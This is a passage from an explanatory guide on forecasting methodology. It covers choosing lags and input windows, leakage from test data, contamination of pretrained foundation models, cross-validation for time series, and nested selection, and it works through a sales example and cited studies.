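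Training time is another setting. As training continues, the error on training data usually keeps falling, while the error on other data falls and then rises, so users stop when the validation error stops improving. Each pass through the training data therefore adds a candidate model. Different random seeds add more, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the windows, which changes the forecasts.

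Published comparisons often omit some of these choices. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, found that some networks for many series include a few weights specific to each series, and that readers could often learn this only from the code. On an electricity dataset, adding such weights cut one network's error by 16% and another's by 10%. On a traffic dataset, they made all four networks worse, though one only slightly. The analyst has one series, so she does not face this choice, but the results show how an unreported setting can decide a comparison.

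Many studies fix the window at 96 steps for every network, which Abdelmalak and colleagues argue favours some networks over others. On a weather dataset, the Crossformer network beat TimeMixer with a window of 96 but lost to it with a window of 336. The researchers used validation error to select windows from lengths between 96 and 720. This selected 96 in only 11% of cases for networks that forecast each series separately, and 96 or 192 in 55% of cases for networks that combine the series. A fair comparison therefore needs a search over windows that uses data other than the test set.

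### Validation against rules of thumb

Leites and colleagues tested how much such a search helps. They used 2,411 monthly series from three forecasting competitions, with 321,734 observations, and trained a feedforward network, NHITS, on each competition's series. They compared 11 ways of choosing a window from 1 to 120 months. Two of the methods used validation error, and the others used rules or statistics computed from the series. The table gives the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) on the test months.

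| How the window was chosen | Window for M3, Tourism and M1 (months) | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Best average rank on validation data | 63, 43, 58 | 15.43% |
| Lowest error on validation data | 17, 43, 66 | 15.44% |
| Partial autocorrelation, 0.01 threshold | 24, 29, 19 | 15.47% |
| 1.25 × the longer of horizon and seasonal cycle | 23, 23, 15 | 15.52% |
| Two seasonal cycles | 24, 24, 24 | 15.59% |
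| Partial autocorrelation, 0.001 threshold | 44, 77, 29 | 15.74% |
| Same length as the horizon | 18, 18, 8 | 15.77% |
| One seasonal cycle | 12, 12, 12 | 16.39% |
| False nearest neighbours, 0.001 tolerance | 5, 7, 4 | 18.72% |
| False nearest neighbours, 0.01 tolerance | 5, 6, 4 | 19.86% |
| Latest value only | 1, 1, 1 | 25.88% |

False nearest neighbours, a method from the study of nonlinear systems, lengthens the window until stretches of the series that look alike still look alike when one more value is included.

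Validation had the lowest error, but the top five methods are within 0.16 percentage points of each other. They chose very different windows, from 17 to 63 months on the M3 series, so the error must change little over a wide range of window lengths. Very short windows did badly on all three collections, and very long ones did worse on two. Leites and colleagues report one error per method and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so the order of the top few may be due to the random seed.

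They also had far more validation data than the analyst. Even their smallest collection had 617 series with 8 validation months each, or 4,936 forecasts, while she has 8 in total. They found that different windows suited different series, so a window that works well on average may be wrong for hers.

A rule of thumb may therefore be better for a short series. The fourth rule in the table, which Bandara and colleagues proposed, gives 1.25 × 4 = 5 quarters for one-step sales forecasts. It leaves 35 training and test windows instead of 28, and the choice does not bias the analyst's test error because she does not compare any scores.

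### Choosing the window on the test set

Many published comparisons choose the window by test error. To measure the effect of this, Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, compared their simple feedforward network, SFNN, with two more complex ones, DUET and iTransformer, on seven datasets at four horizons. They tried four or five window lengths for each network and made the comparison twice, first using the length with the lowest test error, as they say earlier studies had done, and then the length with the lowest validation error. Each figure is an MSE averaged over 10 runs.

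The largest change was in the 720-hour-ahead forecasts for ETTh1, a dataset of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. The table shows those results and the totals over all 28 combinations of dataset and horizon.

| | SFNN | DUET | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 at 720 hours, window chosen on test data | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.516 |
| ETTh1 at 720 hours, window chosen on validation data | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.733 |
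| Average rise in MSE over 28 combinations | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Times best, window chosen on test data | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Times best, window chosen on validation data | 24 | 3 | 1 |

iTransformer's 42% rise is exceptional. Over all 84 results, the median rise was 1.1% and the mean 2.7%, and 22 did not change because both methods led to the same window. These are small numbers, but small differences also separated the networks. SFNN's average advantage over DUET was 1.1% with windows chosen on test data and 2.8% with windows chosen on validation data. The search on test data had helped SFNN's rivals more, which made the contest look closer.

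The rise reflects both luck in the lowest test error and the choice of a worse window, which can happen when the validation period does not resemble the test period. Separating the two would take a third block of data. On ETTh1 the worse window probably explains much of the 42% rise, since luck among four windows would rarely produce a rise that large.

Even so, these datasets are far larger than the analyst's. ETTh1 has 17,420 hourly values. Sun and colleagues left out a weekly influenza dataset because it had fewer than 1,000 time steps and changed too much between training and testing. Results on that dataset varied so much between runs that no network was clearly the best. They also warn against using a single validation period. A forecaster who used 2020 data to choose an influenza model for 2021 would be relying on a very unusual year.

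### Reporting the best of many runs

Sitaula and Opitz examined another source of optimism, training the same network many times and reporting the best run. They forecast the S&P 500's next-day close from 2006 to 2025 with nine predictors, including the latest close, a volatility index and the unemployment rate. They fixed the window at 5 days, following an earlier study, chose the training settings on validation data, and trained each of 24 network layouts 30 times. The test period had 966 trading days.

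| Forecast | Test RMSE (index points) | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best linear regression (lasso) | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Best LSTM, average of 30 runs | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best RNN, average of 30 runs | 53.97 | 0.9972 |

None of the 24 layouts beat persistence on average, although all had a correlation of at least 0.996 with the index. The best layouts were chosen by average test error, so even the figures for the LSTM and RNN are slightly optimistic, which strengthens the negative result.

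The lowest RMSE among 180 runs of single-layer RNNs was 52.99, just below that of persistence, even though the six layouts averaged between 56.2 and 58.8. The best LSTM's lowest RMSE was probably also below that of persistence. Its runs had a standard deviation of 0.56, so if they were roughly normally distributed, the lowest of 30 would be about two standard deviations below the mean, at 52.9. Reporting only that run would have made the LSTM appear to beat persistence.

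Averaging the forecasts of several runs is a better way to use them. Sitaula and Opitz averaged 10 runs of the best LSTM and 10 of the best RNN, which reduced the RMSE to 53.90 and 53.71, respectively. Persistence was still more accurate, but not significantly so (p = 0.18 and 0.25). Averaging does not reduce the effect of luck in the test period, because every run forecasts the same 966 days.

They name two further practices that make published accuracy look better. Some studies leave out the persistence forecast, and others smooth the index before testing, so the network has to match a less noisy series than the real one. They estimate that all three practices together could reduce an RMSE of about 55 to about 34. Most of the reduction would come from smoothing (10 to 20 points), while reporting the best run would account for 1 to 3 points.

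### Building windows before splitting the data

Test data can also leak into training if the analyst builds all 28 windows and then assigns them to training and test sets at random. For example, if the window that forecasts quarter 30 is in the test set and the one that forecasts quarter 31 is in the training set, the training data include quarter 30's sales, the value the model must forecast in the test.

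In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured the effect of building windows before splitting the data, using an LSTM with a 10-day window on 1,462 days of temperatures. For comparison, they also split the days first and built windows within each part. They tested both orders with a two-way split (80% training, 20% test), a three-way split with validation data, and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data in turn is the test set and the model trains on the rest.

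| Validation method | Days ahead | RMSE, split first | RMSE, windows first | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way split | 1 | 1.660 | 1.657 | 0.2% |
| Three-way split | 1 | 1.685 | 1.652 | 1.9% |
| Ten-fold | 1 | 1.936 | 1.865 | 3.7% |
| Two-way split | 3 | 2.033 | 1.980 | 2.6% |
| Three-way split | 3 | 2.610 | 2.480 | 5.0% |
| Ten-fold | 3 | 2.893 | 2.299 | 20.5% |

When the test period comes last, a one-day-ahead training window cannot contain any test day, so it hardly matters whether the windows are built before or after the data are split. In ten-fold cross-validation, most test blocks have training data on both sides, and if the windows are built before the split, those just after a test block include its days as inputs.

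The exact percentages are less reliable. For forecasts two days ahead, ten-fold cross-validation showed an improvement of 19.3%, or 0.40 in RMSE, but the RMSE of the split-first version had a standard deviation of 0.47 between runs. That version also has some leakage, because it still trains on days after the test block. The two-way split has no validation data, yet training ended when an error stopped improving. If that was the test error, every two-way result is somewhat too good.

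The sales analyst cannot split her data first and then build windows inside each part, because her 8 test quarters are too few for a 12-quarter window. She can build the windows first and assign each one to the training or test set by the date of its target. A test window may include training quarters as inputs, because a forecaster would already know them. If she forecasts four quarters at once, she must also drop the three windows whose targets fall in both the training and test periods.

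### Pretrained models and the window

A pretrained forecasting model, or time-series foundation model, is a network that its developer trains once on a large collection of series. Examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. The user supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without fitting any weights, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Since the user would not need training rows, these models could remove much of the problem with short series.

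The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that the length of the history, called the context, still affects accuracy. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast Poland's electricity load a day ahead. Chronos-2's error fell from 6.7% with 120 hours of context to 4.4% with 624 hours. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% to 21% as the context grew from 180 to 1,260 seconds, then rose to 22.5% at 2,460 seconds. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found that longer contexts helped with solar and wind power, but that extending the context beyond 12 hours made little difference for electricity load.

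An analyst with 40 quarters of data hardly has to choose an input window for a pretrained forecasting model, because the whole series fits. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, list context limits of 512 values for Moirai and 2,048 for Chronos-Bolt. They compared six pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 datasets. On 16 of these, the pretrained models forecast better than the classical methods, however much training data the classical methods had. For series with some seasonality and fewer than 700 training values, they recommend a pretrained model when only a small part of the history is available. With the full history, a pretrained model was still best on 6 of the 10 such series. Adjusting the pretrained weights to a short series made forecasts worse by up to 52%.

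This evidence is weaker for the sales data than it looks. Their shortest series has 44 quarterly values, but it is an average of up to 50 series, so it is probably smoother than one company's sales. Its test period is also only long enough for one eight-quarter forecast. They compared the best of six pretrained models with the best of four classical methods, choosing both by test error, which gave the pretrained models more chances to do well by luck. The analyst would face the same risk if she tried all six models on her 8 test quarters and reported the best result.

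### Overlap between training data and test sets

Developers train these models on public archives, and researchers often test them on series from the same archives, so a model may have been trained on the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), by Meyer and colleagues, distinguishes direct leakage, where the test series itself was in the training data, from indirect leakage, where a closely related series was. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, report Meyer and colleagues' finding that all but a small minority of the datasets in circulation have been in at least one model's training data. They add that the ETT transformer data, the source of ETTh1, are in every model's training data.

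Outsiders often cannot check whether a model was trained on the data used to test it. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most developers do not publish exact cutoff dates for their training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tries to infer overlap from how quickly a model's error falls, and how far its weights move, during brief additional training, and covers six models and 187 datasets.

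Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoided direct leakage by testing only on data from 2026, after the release of every model they used. They compared 13 methods on seven groups of series. Pretrained models were the most accurate in five groups, and Theta, a classical method, ranked first on electricity. On daily exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from a seasonal naïve forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The models' 80% prediction intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes on average, and Moirai's contained only 71%. A manager who used these intervals to set inventory levels would run out of stock more often than planned.

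Even on new test data, a model can still have an advantage on the types of series it was trained on. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data. On Wikipedia series, the TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places better than the Chronos models, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. This is a real advantage in forecasting page views, and training on related series is not in itself leakage, as the review of forecasting methods notes. However, a high score on page views is weak evidence of how well a model will forecast quarterly sales.

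The best measurement of direct leakage so far suggests that it can be small. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, checked value by value that 299 stretches of US rainfall records from 2010 to 2014 were in the Chronos training files. They compared these with 300 stretches from nearby gauges whose records were not in the files. Chronos forecast the rainfall it had trained on slightly less accurately. After adjusting for difficulty, they concluded that training on those records could have lowered the model's error score by at most about 5%, or 5.7% after allowing for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

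The effect is probably small because the training data contained too little repetition. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's training included each day of these records only about once. When they added copies of series to the training data, most models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions before they forecast those series measurably better. The gauge comparison covers one type of data and one family of models, and it doesn't measure indirect leakage, because both groups of gauges had related weather data in training. They cite an experiment on indirect leakage by Meyer's group, in which related series from the same period changed a small network's error by about 12% on average.

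Indirect leakage is the more likely problem for the sales analyst. Her company's sales are presumably not in any public archive, but a model released this year may have trained on economic series that cover her test quarters. *MACROCAST* (2026) deals with a similar problem in macroeconomic forecasting by retuning its model at each forecast date on artificial series. These series come from econometric models estimated only from figures published by that date.

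## Choosing lags on data before the test period

An analyst can choose lags by forecast error without making the reported test error too optimistic if the choice uses only errors from before the test period. In the sales example, that leaves 20 rows for both fitting the coefficients and comparing the lags.

### A single validation period

The simplest method splits the 20 rows before the test period by date. The analyst fits every candidate set of lags on rows 1 to 12, forecasts rows 13 to 20 and keeps the set with the lowest validation error. She refits that set on rows 1 to 20 and forecasts rows 21 to 28. She reports the error on those last 8 rows, because the chosen set's validation error is the lowest of several and therefore too low on average. She then refits the same lags on all 28 rows to forecast the next quarter. If she tries other lags because she dislikes the test error, the test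 quarters become validation data and she has no test data left.

Fitting on only 12 rows favors models with few lags, because estimating each coefficient adds to the forecast error. For independent rows and normally distributed predictors, a regression with k lags fitted to n rows has an average squared forecast error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n\,(n-k-2)}$$

where σ² is the variance that the lags would leave unexplained if the analyst knew the true coefficients. With 12 rows this is 1.20σ² for one lag and 1.81σ² for four. The three extra lags would therefore have to cut σ² by a third before the longer model forecast better. With the 28 rows that she will eventually fit, a cut of 12% would be enough. The validation period can thus reject lags that would have improved the final model. If the analyst ruled out lags above 4 in advance, she would have 36 rows and could fit on 20 of them,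 which lowers the required cut to 18%.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

In rolling-origin evaluation, the analyst forecasts from a series of dates. She fits a candidate on rows 1 to 12 and forecasts row 13, refits it on rows 1 to 13 and forecasts row 14, and continues until she has forecast row 20. Pellegrino (2020), in *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife*, writes the resulting error as

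$$\frac{1}{T-t_0}\sum_{t=t_0}^{T-1}\left(y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1|t}\right)^2$$

where the forecast of each value uses only data up to the value before it. Here t₀ is 12 and T is 20, so each candidate's score is an average of 8 squared errors. The candidate's lags stay the same throughout, but the analyst re-estimates everything else at each step, including any trend, seasonal adjustment or prewhitening filter. Estimating one of these on all 20 rows would leak later quarters into earlier forecasts.

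The window in this example expands. With a fixed window of 12 rows, she would drop row 1 when she added row 13, which would keep old data from distorting the coefficients if customers' behavior had changed. On a short series, however, keeping the old rows usually helps more than this protection. Authors also use the terms differently. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, reserves "rolling-origin" for a version that scores each fitted model on all the remaining data, so the most recent observations count several times.

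With a rolling origin, the analyst still validates on the same quarters, rows 13 to 20, but the later forecasts come from models fitted to up to 19 rows, so the errors are closer to those of the final model. Starting earlier would add validation points but require fitting regressions to even fewer rows. The 12-lag candidate has 13 coefficients, so it cannot produce a forecast before row 14. Since all candidates need the same validation rows, including it leaves 7 points for every model.

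An h-step forecast requires leaving out the h − 1 rows between the last training target and the validation target. For example, if an analyst forecasts sales four quarters ahead from row 12, her target is row 16, and her regression cannot include rows 13 to 15 because those sales have not happened yet. The same gap applies before the test period. To forecast row 21 four quarters ahead, she must choose her lags using only data through row 17.

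| Plan, starting with 12 training rows | Rows used for fitting | Validation forecasts | Test forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single validation period, one quarter ahead | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Expanding window, one quarter ahead | 12 to 19 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed window, one quarter ahead | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Expanding window, four quarters ahead, test from row 21 | 12 to 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Expanding window, four quarters ahead, test from row 24 | 12 to 16 | 5 | 5 |

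Even the five validation errors in the last plan are not independent, because year-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart overlap.

After choosing the lags, the analyst refits the model with those lags on every row available before the first test forecast. During the test, she may update the coefficients each quarter, as she would in practice. Choosing the lags again each test quarter is a different procedure, called nested selection.

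### How noisy eight validation quarters are

Eight validation quarters are as noisy as the 8 test quarters in the earlier example. There, lag 1 had a true MSE of 1 and the other 11 lags had 1.1, but lag 1 had the lowest measured MSE only about one time in five. Compared with just one of those lags, it would have the lower measured MSE only about two times in three. Raising that to 95% would take about 108 validation quarters, or 27 years. The analyst can't wait that long, but she can shorten the list of candidates.

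Choosing lags on earlier data removes bias from the test error, but it is still noisy. If the 8 test errors are independent and normal, an RMSE of 4 gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.7 for the true RMSE. A manager who sets stock levels from this estimate also needs the interval.

### Ordinary cross-validation and the dispute about it

Cross-validation with five random groups of 4 rows, each forecast from the other 16, would give the analyst 20 validation errors instead of 8. However, the training rows for most of those forecasts would include later quarters.

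Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that cross-validation is acceptable for models that use only the target's own lags, provided their errors are uncorrelated. Once a row includes every lag that matters, the remaining error is new noise that the neighboring rows' errors do not help predict. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) describe the supporting simulations in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*. The simulations used 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes, and cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single test period when the model was correctly specified.

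Some candidate models may not meet that condition. If sales depend on lags 1 and 4, a model with only lag 1 has correlated errors, so the argument does not cover it. The analyst can check a model's residuals for leftover autocorrelation. *CVar {forecast}*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents an R function for cross-validating autoregressions that includes such a check, the Ljung–Box test. The test uses 24 lags by default, more than 20 rows can supply, and a test on a series this short would usually miss moderate autocorrelation.

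Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Take the version that leaves out one row at a time. Let μᵢ be the part of row i's target that a perfect model would predict, εᵢ the unpredictable part, and μ̃₋ᵢ the forecast from a model fitted without row i. The squared validation error is

$$(\mu_i+\varepsilon_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2=\varepsilon_i^2+2(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})\,\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2$$

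The first term averages σ² for every candidate. The last term is the squared distance between the forecast and the perfect forecast, which is what the analyst wants to compare. If the middle term does not average zero, the ranking can change. The part containing μᵢ averages zero, which leaves −2 times the average of μ̃₋ᵢεᵢ.

With independent data that product also averages zero, because a model fitted without row i does not depend on εᵢ. In a lag regression, the fitted model does depend on it. Suppose a one-off order raises sales in quarter 20. Leaving out the row that forecasts quarter 20 removes those sales as a target, but they are still the lag-1 predictor in the row for quarter 21. The fitted coefficient therefore depends on the surprise in the quarter used to test it. This happens even if errors are unpredictable from earlier errors, because the dependence runs through later rows. The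 last row is the only exception, since no later row uses its target as a predictor.

The bias can differ between candidates, so cross-validation can favor the wrong one even on average. The bias disappears as the series grows. According to Lusompa, Bergmeir and colleagues in effect assumed that the middle term was negligible and analyzed only the last one, asking whether dependence between errors makes the fitted forecasts more variable. Their argument may be right about that term without removing the bias. The size of the bias is still an open question. Lusompa uses a one-lag example to prove that the bias exists but does not estimate its size, and the favorable simulations used series of 200 values, much longer than a series of 20 rows.

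As possible remedies, Lusompa points to block methods that Chu and Marron published in 1991 and Burman, Chow and Nolan in 1994. The 1994 method, h-block cross-validation, excludes the validation row and h rows on each side of it from fitting. This reduces the dependence between the validation row and the fitting rows but doesn't remove it. If sales have an autocorrelation of 0.8 that decays geometrically, 41% of a surprise remains after four quarters and 17% after eight. The method also removes many of the fitting rows, a serious drawback in short samples, as Pellegrino notes. With h = 4, a validation row in the middle of the 20 leaves 11 rows for fitting, and with h = 8 it leaves 3.

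Blocked cross-validation keeps each group of validation rows together, such as rows 5 to 8, so only the rows at the edges of a block have close neighbors in the training data. Some researchers also drop a few training rows on either side of each block.

### Comparisons of validation schemes

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real series, most with thousands of values. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series and compared its estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30%. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, and methods that keep the data in time order overestimated it. A repeated holdout was the most accurate. It picks 10 random dates, and for each one it trains on the data before that date and tests on the data just after it.

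Ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on the half of the 62 series that were stationary by a statistical test, but was among the worst methods on the other half. Varying the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect on the estimates' errors, so the study does not support the common advice that cross-validation is especially suited to small samples.

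Schnaubelt's simulations show which kind of change in a series makes validation estimates less accurate. In each of 1,000 replications, Schnaubelt generated an autoregressive series of 10,000 values, used eight validation schemes to estimate a model's accuracy from the first 80%, and compared the estimates with the model's accuracy on the last 20%. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) gap between estimated and actual R² for linear regression, calculated from Schnaubelt's results.

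| What changes over time | Random cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Expanding window | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Mean, in jumps | 0.161 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Coefficients, shrinking steadily | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Coefficients, in cycles | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Coefficients, wandering at random | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.097 |

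Cross-validation is slightly better when nothing changes or when changes reverse. When the coefficients drift in one direction, it misses the drift that will affect the final model, because it trains on data from both sides of the validation rows. A single recent block is the least accurate of these four choices for a stable series but the most accurate when the coefficients wander.

Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model with one lag. Leaving out a small curvature term, it is

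$$R^2 \approx \varphi_v^2-(\varphi_v-\varphi_t)^2-\frac{1-\varphi_t^2}{n}$$

where φₜ is the coefficient in the training period, φᵥ the coefficient in the validation period and n the number of training rows. The second term is the cost of drift and the third the cost of having little data. Take a coefficient of 0.5. Training on 12 rows instead of 20 costs about 0.025 in R², while a change in the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 costs 0.01. The approximation is rough at this size, but it suggests that on 20 rows, unlike on 8,000, lost data can matter more than moderate drift.

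A method can estimate errors badly and still rank models well, because a bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their order. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore tested selection directly. They used 10 methods to choose among 50 models on each of 3,111 series, then checked the choice on the last 30% of the data. The methods picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, against 2% for a random pick. However, the chosen model's RMSE was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% above the best model's, with a single holdout performing worst.

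The loss was larger on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, at about 1.2% to 1.4% for most methods and 2.25% for the single holdout. Ordinary cross-validation was among the best, at 1.3%. Rolling forecasts did slightly better when the researchers discarded the earliest steps, which have the fewest training rows.

These hit rates are probably too low, because the "best" model was whichever of the 50 had the lowest test error, and that partly depends on luck. The models also differed in algorithm and settings but all used the same lags, and every series had at least about 500 values. The useful results for the sales analyst are that a single validation period is the weakest way to choose and that the loss grows as the series gets shorter.

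### The split date can be searched too

All these methods need a start date for the test period, and an analyst can try several. Hansen and Timmermann (2011) note in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* that economists have no agreed rule for choosing the date. Some studies reserve the first 10 or 20 years for estimation, while others fix the length of the test period.

They calculated how often a researcher who tries every date for starting the test period, and reports the best result, would find a false advantage. In their simplest case, one forecast is the average of past values and the other is always zero. The true average is zero, so the first forecast has no real advantage, and a test at the 5% level should find one only 5% of the time. If the researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the lowest p-value, the rate rises to about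 14%. For larger models, it can exceed 15%. To bring the rate back to 5%, the researcher would have to require a p-value of about 1% or less.

Late splits carry the greatest risk of a false alarm. Searching only the split points between 80% and 90% of the sample is enough to raise the false-alarm rate above 10%, because a few lucky forecasts can easily dominate a short test period. When the advantage is real, the lowest p-value tends to come from an early split, which leaves a long test period. A low p-value from a short test period is therefore weaker evidence than the same p-value from a long one.

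The effect can arise without dishonesty. Hansen and Timmermann point out that different researchers may each try one date, and the dates that gave good results can influence later choices. The sales analyst can protect herself by fixing the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as having eight test quarters so that each season appears twice.

### The case against holding data out

Some econometricians think that a short series should not have a test period at all. One objection is that holding out data lowers power, the chance of detecting a lag that really matters. Hansen and Timmermann cite Inoue and Kilian (2004) on the generally weak power of out-of-sample tests. The loss can be severe, as in the sales example. Suppose lag 4 has a true correlation of 0.45 with sales and the rows are independent.

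| Test for lag 4 | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| All 28 rows, lag fixed in advance, 5% level | 68% |
| All 28 rows, 5% level divided by 12 to allow for a search over 12 lags | 33% |
| The 8 test quarters alone, 5% level | 19% |

Even after correction for the search over lags, the test on all the data is more likely to find the lag than a test on the 8 held-out quarters. The figure for the held-out quarters is also too high, because it is calculated as if the analyst had already picked lag 4 from the first 20 rows.

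The other objection is that a holdout does not prevent data mining. An analyst can look at the test error, change the lags and test again, and readers will see only the final version. A researcher who would misreport a search on the full sample could also misreport a search on the holdout. A holdout protects against this only if the analyst uses the test data once, which splitting the data can't enforce.

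Both objections are strong if the aim is to establish whether a lag matters, but weaker if it is to state how accurate the forecasts will be. A significance test on all 28 rows doesn't give the manager an error estimate for new quarters, and it assumes that the relationship stayed the same throughout. Correcting for the search also works only if the analyst remembers everything she tried, whereas an untouched test period gives an error estimate that the search hasn't biased, even if she has lost count.

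The argument for information criteria such as AICc depends on the same arithmetic. The two one-lag models with true MSEs of 1 and 1.1 have the same number of coefficients, so choosing between them by any such criterion means choosing the one that fits better.

| How the analyst compares the two lags | Chance of choosing the better one | Test quarters left |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 8 validation quarters | 67% | 8 |
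| Fit on the first 20 rows | 76% | 8 |
| Fit on all 28 rows | 80% | 0 |

For a linear regression on a series this short, AICc on the first 20 rows is therefore a better way to choose lags than a validation period, and it leaves the test period untouched. Using all 28 rows improves the choice only a little more, but it makes sense when the analyst needs the best available forecast now and can wait for new quarters to measure its accuracy. Pellegrino also sees a benefit in using the full sample once when a series is very short, but warns that the result understates the forecast error.

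Validation is better than an information criterion if the relationship may have changed recently, because the criterion gives old and new quarters equal weight. It is also better for neural networks, because the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network can overfit. The argument for criteria is weaker for a longer series, because holding back 100 rows out of 1,000 still leaves 900 for fitting.

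### Choosing lags for hospital forecasts

In *Nowcasting reported covid-19 hospitalizations using de-identified, aggregated medical insurance claims data*, Shen, Rumack and colleagues (2025) had enough data to keep the choice of lags completely separate from the evaluation. A nowcast estimates a current value that officials have not yet reported. The researchers asked how well insurance claims could replace daily hospital reports in each US state if those reports had arrived only monthly from April to November 2021, or had stopped in December 2021.

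The predictors were the shares of inpatient and outpatient claims with a COVID-19 diagnosis. The lag matters because claims arrive late, so today's figure is incomplete and unstable, while one from three weeks ago is nearly final but out of date. For each lag, Shen and colleagues calculated each predictor's correlation with hospitalizations, its correlation with its own final value, and the share of claims that had arrived. They used only data from November 2020 to March 2021, before the first nowcast, and averaged the results over the states.

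A lag of 6 days had the highest correlation with hospitalizations and did well on the other two measures. The model also included lags of 13 and 20 days to capture slower effects. The lags are a week apart because each signal is a seven-day average. The calculation used final figures for the early months, which were not available at the time, but no hospitalizations from the evaluation period affected the choice of lags.

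They used rolling validation to choose another setting, how quickly the regression discounts old data. Each month they tried 25 values, used each one to forecast the previous two months from earlier data, and kept the value with the lowest average error.

With monthly reports, the best version of the model was off by an average of 0.405 hospitalizations per 100,000 people and explained about 75% of the variance. After the reports stopped, the versions explained only 10% to 37%. The lag choice cannot have inflated either result. The later test period was also useful because a criterion computed on the early months could not have measured how much accuracy the model would lose in the Omicron wave without new reports to refit it.

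Shen and colleagues also tried simpler models on the evaluation period. After the reports stopped, a regression on inpatient claims alone missed by 33.5 hospitalizations a day on average, compared with 39.0 for the regression with both signals. If they had switched to the simpler model and reported 33.5 as its expected error, they would have been selecting on test data.

For each date, they gave the model only the version of the claims data available then, which exposed a failure in New York. On June 8, 2021, a large revision raised May's outpatient figures. The state's regression had a negative coefficient on its longest outpatient lag, so the nowcasts for much of June fell below zero. A test on the final figures would probably have missed the problem, because the model would have been fitted to data that already included the revision.

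## Nested selection and tests that allow for the search

An analyst who chooses her lag once, using the 20 rows before the test period, gets a test error that is not biased by the search. In practice, she would probably repeat the search as new sales figures arrived. Nested selection tests this procedure by repeating the whole search before each test date, using only earlier rows.

### Repeating the choice at every test date

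Suppose the candidates are 12 regressions with one lag each, and the analyst compares them by rolling-origin evaluation. She uses inner validation dates to choose a lag and outer test dates to measure the error she will report. With six inner dates and eight outer dates, the steps are:

1. Take row 21 as the outer test date and ignore every row from 21 onwards.
2. Use the last six remaining rows, 15 to 20, as inner validation dates.
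3. For each lag, make a rolling forecast of each of these six rows, starting with a regression fitted to rows 1 to 14.
4. Average each lag's six squared errors and choose the lag with the lowest average.
5. Refit that lag's regression to rows 1 to 20, forecast row 21 and record the error.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for rows 22 to 28, using all the rows before each test date.
7. Report the RMSE of the eight recorded errors.
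8. To forecast the next quarter, run the same search on all 28 rows, with rows 23 to 28 as the inner dates.

Steps 1 to 6 take 8 × 12 × 6 = 576 fits to choose the lags and 8 refits to make the forecasts. Many of these fits are identical. For example, the regression on lag 3 fitted to rows 1 to 17 appears in the searches for test rows 21 to 24. An analyst who stores and reuses the results needs only 157 fits. This is safe if she also re-estimates any trend or seasonal adjustment at every fit.

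### What the nested error measures

The eight errors measure the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of lag. If the procedure chooses lag 1 at five dates and lag 4 at three, the reported RMSE is not the accuracy of either lag. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, also distinguishes evaluating a selection algorithm from evaluating one model fixed in advance. A manager who will use the same procedure to forecast every quarter needs the first kind of estimate, but it is of little use to an engineer looking for a true delay.

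If the chosen lag changes from date to date, the candidates are probably nearly tied, or the relationship is changing. *Nested Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Tuning*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python package temporalcv, suggests using a simpler model, taking the most common choice, or averaging the models chosen at different dates. Taking the most common lag differs slightly from the procedure the analyst tested, so the nested error applies to it only approximately. She should not pick the lag that did best on the outer test dates, because that would be another search on test data.

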